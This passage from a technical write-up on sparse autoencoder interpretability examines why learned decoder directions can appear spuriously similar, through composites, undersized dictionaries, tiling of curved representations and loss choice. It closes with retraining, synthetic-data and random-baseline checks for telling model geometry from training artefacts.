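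It may also be unclear which features are the composites. A reader commenting on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. The same plane can be described by $u$ and $v$ or by $u+v$ and $u-v$, and the SAE's training data don't include which pair the experimenter chose. This objection is strongest when $u$ and $v$ always occur together. If each also occurs alone, tokens with only $u$ or only $v$ lie along that feature's axis, and an SAE can reconstruct them most sparsely with features for $u$ and $v$.

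A narrow dictionary can produce close features because it has too few of them. Suppose that some tokens are about court cases and others about clinical trials, never both, and that half of each group also has a formal style. The three properties are perpendicular and have strength 1, but the dictionary has only two features for them. If one feature is active per token, the best direction for the court tokens is about

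$$0.85\,\text{court} + 0.53\,\text{formal}$$

and the best direction for the clinical tokens has the same share of "formal". The two features have a cosine of $0.53^2 \approx 0.28$, more than ten standard deviations above zero in 2,304 dimensions. Someone might conclude that the model sees law and medicine as similar, when the features only share a style that has no feature of its own. It is a local version of the inflation that a component shared by the whole dictionary would cause. Adding a feature for formal style would let the other two return to right angles.

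### Tiling a curve

The last cause applies when the model represents a quantity along a curve or surface. If an SAE spaces $n$ features equally around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine of $\cos(2\pi/n)$. Increasing $n$ brings them closer together, but it only divides the same circle more finely and adds no new concept. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling.

The L1 penalty explains why an SAE might do it. A point that lies exactly on a decoder direction needs one feature with activation 1. A point between two directions needs both, and their activations add up to more than 1. If the SAE reconstructs every point exactly from its two nearest directions, the average total activation is

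$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

| Features on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.073 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.006 |
| 36 | 0.98 | 1.003 |

Seven features would suit the days of the week, and their closeness might reflect distinctions that people make. With 36 features, each would cover 10 degrees of the circle, and a threshold of 0.7 would link them all in a ring of apparent near-duplicates.

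Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points around a circle. The larger SAEs tiled the circle, with each feature firing on a narrower arc, and the loss fell slightly with each increase in size. The loss levelled off only after dozens of features were on the circle. On spheres with more dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 features.

Using many features to tile one surface could waste much of a large dictionary. In one simulation, the most common property was a surface that could be tiled almost without limit, and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct properties. Whether this waste occurs depends on how quickly further tiling stops being useful compared with how quickly the remaining properties become rarer.

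The tiling disappeared when the points varied in distance from the centre. This variation is more realistic because a property can be present at different strengths. The loss then levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. On a circle this means four features, with neighbours at right angles.

A likely reason is that the encoder compares its input with a fixed threshold, so narrow tiles work at only one distance. For a feature to fire only within 15 degrees of its direction when points are at distance 1, its threshold has to be $\cos 15° \approx 0.97$. With that threshold, the feature fires within 61 degrees at distance 2 and never fires at distance 0.9.

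Evidence from real dictionaries is mixed. Michaud and colleagues found that few features had an extremely close neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead. Many of the live features in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, so the SAE may have begun to tile something before one feature in each pair died, but this is speculation. An SAE for the image model InceptionV1 had many more very close pairs, which could be tiles or duplicates. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling affects real SAEs on a large scale.

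### How the angles change with the loss

If decoder angles came only from the language model, training an SAE on the same layer with a different loss should give about the same angles. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) provides a test by comparing ordinary SAEs, which learn to reconstruct one layer's activations, with end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output. To train an end-to-end SAE, Braun and colleagues replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and penalise any change in the predicted probabilities. A third version is also trained to reproduce the activations of later layers.

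They compared three such SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training target | Active features per token | Live features | Average cosine to nearest neighbour, relative to ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | – |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.166 lower |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.04 lower |

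The choice of loss clearly matters. The first difference is large, given that the average nearest-neighbour cosines in the multi-layer SAEs were all below 0.3. Braun and colleagues also found this difference across other sparsity settings. The number of live features doesn't explain it, and neither do fewer active features, if stronger sparsity generally brings directions closer.

Braun and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs split features in ways that help reconstruction but don't matter for the model's predictions. This is plausible because two features with the same effect on the output are redundant for an SAE trained only to preserve the output. But such an SAE can also depart further from the model's own activations. Its reconstructions were much worse at every later layer, and its features were not robust across random seeds. Requiring it to also match later layers removed about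 three quarters of the difference in cosine similarity. Much of the extra separation may therefore come from directions that the model doesn't normally use.

Other methods target the relations between features directly. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes high cosines between decoder directions within chunks of the dictionary. Lower cosines would show that the penalty works, but not that the new directions are closer to the underlying ones.

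Whether the penalty moves the decoders closer to the underlying directions depends on where those directions were. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and the SAE has absorbed one into the other, pushing the decoders apart can restore the correct directions. But if two underlying features have a cosine of 0.6, rotating each decoder about 10 degrees away from the other halves the decoders' cosine to 0.3. If the features fire separately, this loses only 2.8% of their squared activation. A penalty can therefore remove half of a real similarity while barely affecting reconstruction, so a small increase in error doesn't guarantee that the new angles are right.

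Levinson uses a less direct penalty. A small meta-SAE with 1,800 features tries to reconstruct the decoder directions of the main SAE while both are training. The main SAE's loss includes the average over its features of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, and $\sigma^2$ controls how close a reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. The term is near 1 when the meta-SAE can build a direction easily from a few shared parts. It therefore discourages composites without penalising every close pair equally.

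In the best setting for GPT-2 large, the average absolute phi between features fell by 7.5%, and a score for how well descriptions predict firing rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson doesn't report how decoder similarity changed, but phi and the description score are better tests than it would be, because the penalty doesn't act on either directly.

The fall in phi is only about 2% when measured against four other SAEs trained without the penalty. Those averaged about 0.00215, while the original comparison SAE averaged 0.00227. Both the 2% fall and the gap between the four SAEs and the original comparison SAE are larger than the variation Levinson reports among the four. Description scores rose for only 51.6% of matched features. A good description score is also weak evidence of recovery, since SAEs with nearly random directions can score well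 on such tests.

Some individual changes look useful. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for "cookies" covered both food and web browsers, and joint training gave the food sense its own feature. Joint training also produced two features for the browser sense, both about privacy and tracking, so some related features remained. In GPT-2 large, the strongest penalty made results worse, raising phi by 2.6–3.8% and the error by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to an overly strong penalty separating directions that genuinely share structure.

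### Retraining, synthetic data and random baselines

Changing one training setting at a time can help to identify the cause of a close pair. The derivations and experiments above suggest these changes:

| Cause of closeness | More active features per token | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby directions in the model | Pair stays close | Pair stays close |
| Absorption | Pair moves apart | Pair stays close or gets closer |
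| Composites | Pair moves apart | More such pairs |
| Mixing in a narrow dictionary | Little change | Pair moves apart |
| Tiling | Pair moves apart | Neighbours get closer |

In the multi-layer SAEs described earlier, nearest neighbours moved apart as more features were active and got closer as dictionaries grew. This pattern is expected from absorption, composites and tiling, and it suggests that the sparsity constraint causes some of the closeness. But these results are averages over whole dictionaries. Chance also brings neighbours slightly closer in a larger dictionary, and a new training run can replace the features being compared. It is safer to match each pair of features to its counterparts in the new dictionary by both direction and firing record.

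Retraining the SAE with another random seed tests for noise in training but not for a bias in the objective. A pair that is close in only one run may be an accident, which is a real risk in large dictionaries, where many directions have no match after a new random start. But a pair can be close in every run without being close in the model, because every run uses the same loss and absorption can recur each time. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

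Synthetic data can reveal such a bias because the correct angles are known. In the four-property experiment, the correct cosine between parent and child was zero, so all of their similarity came from training. Most synthetic tests have perpendicular properties, however, so a method that always pushes directions apart would do well on them even if it destroyed real closeness in a language model. A fair test needs some underlying directions that are close and others that are not.

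Random decoder directions show how much closeness to expect from dimension and dictionary size alone. Real SAEs exceed that baseline, but it includes no training, so it can't separate the model's contribution from that of the loss. The copied activation space in Mendel's argument suggests a better baseline. A researcher could take the feature activations of a trained SAE, give each feature a new random direction, and sum these directions, weighted by the activations, to make artificial activation vectors. The features would occur together just as they did originally, but their directions would be close only by chance. Training a new SAE on these vectors with the same settings would show how much closeness the loss and the firing patterns produce without the model's geometry.

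This baseline would still underestimate the effect of the loss. If the original SAE has already absorbed a parent into its children, the parent does not fire on their tokens in the copied activations, and the new SAE has nothing left to absorb. The word data of Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem, because the text determines which words occur together and the small network's weights give the true angles. They propose using the data as a benchmark for SAEs. Since some of those angles are small and others are near 90 degrees, the benchmark could detect both false closeness and real closeness that an SAE fails to preserve.
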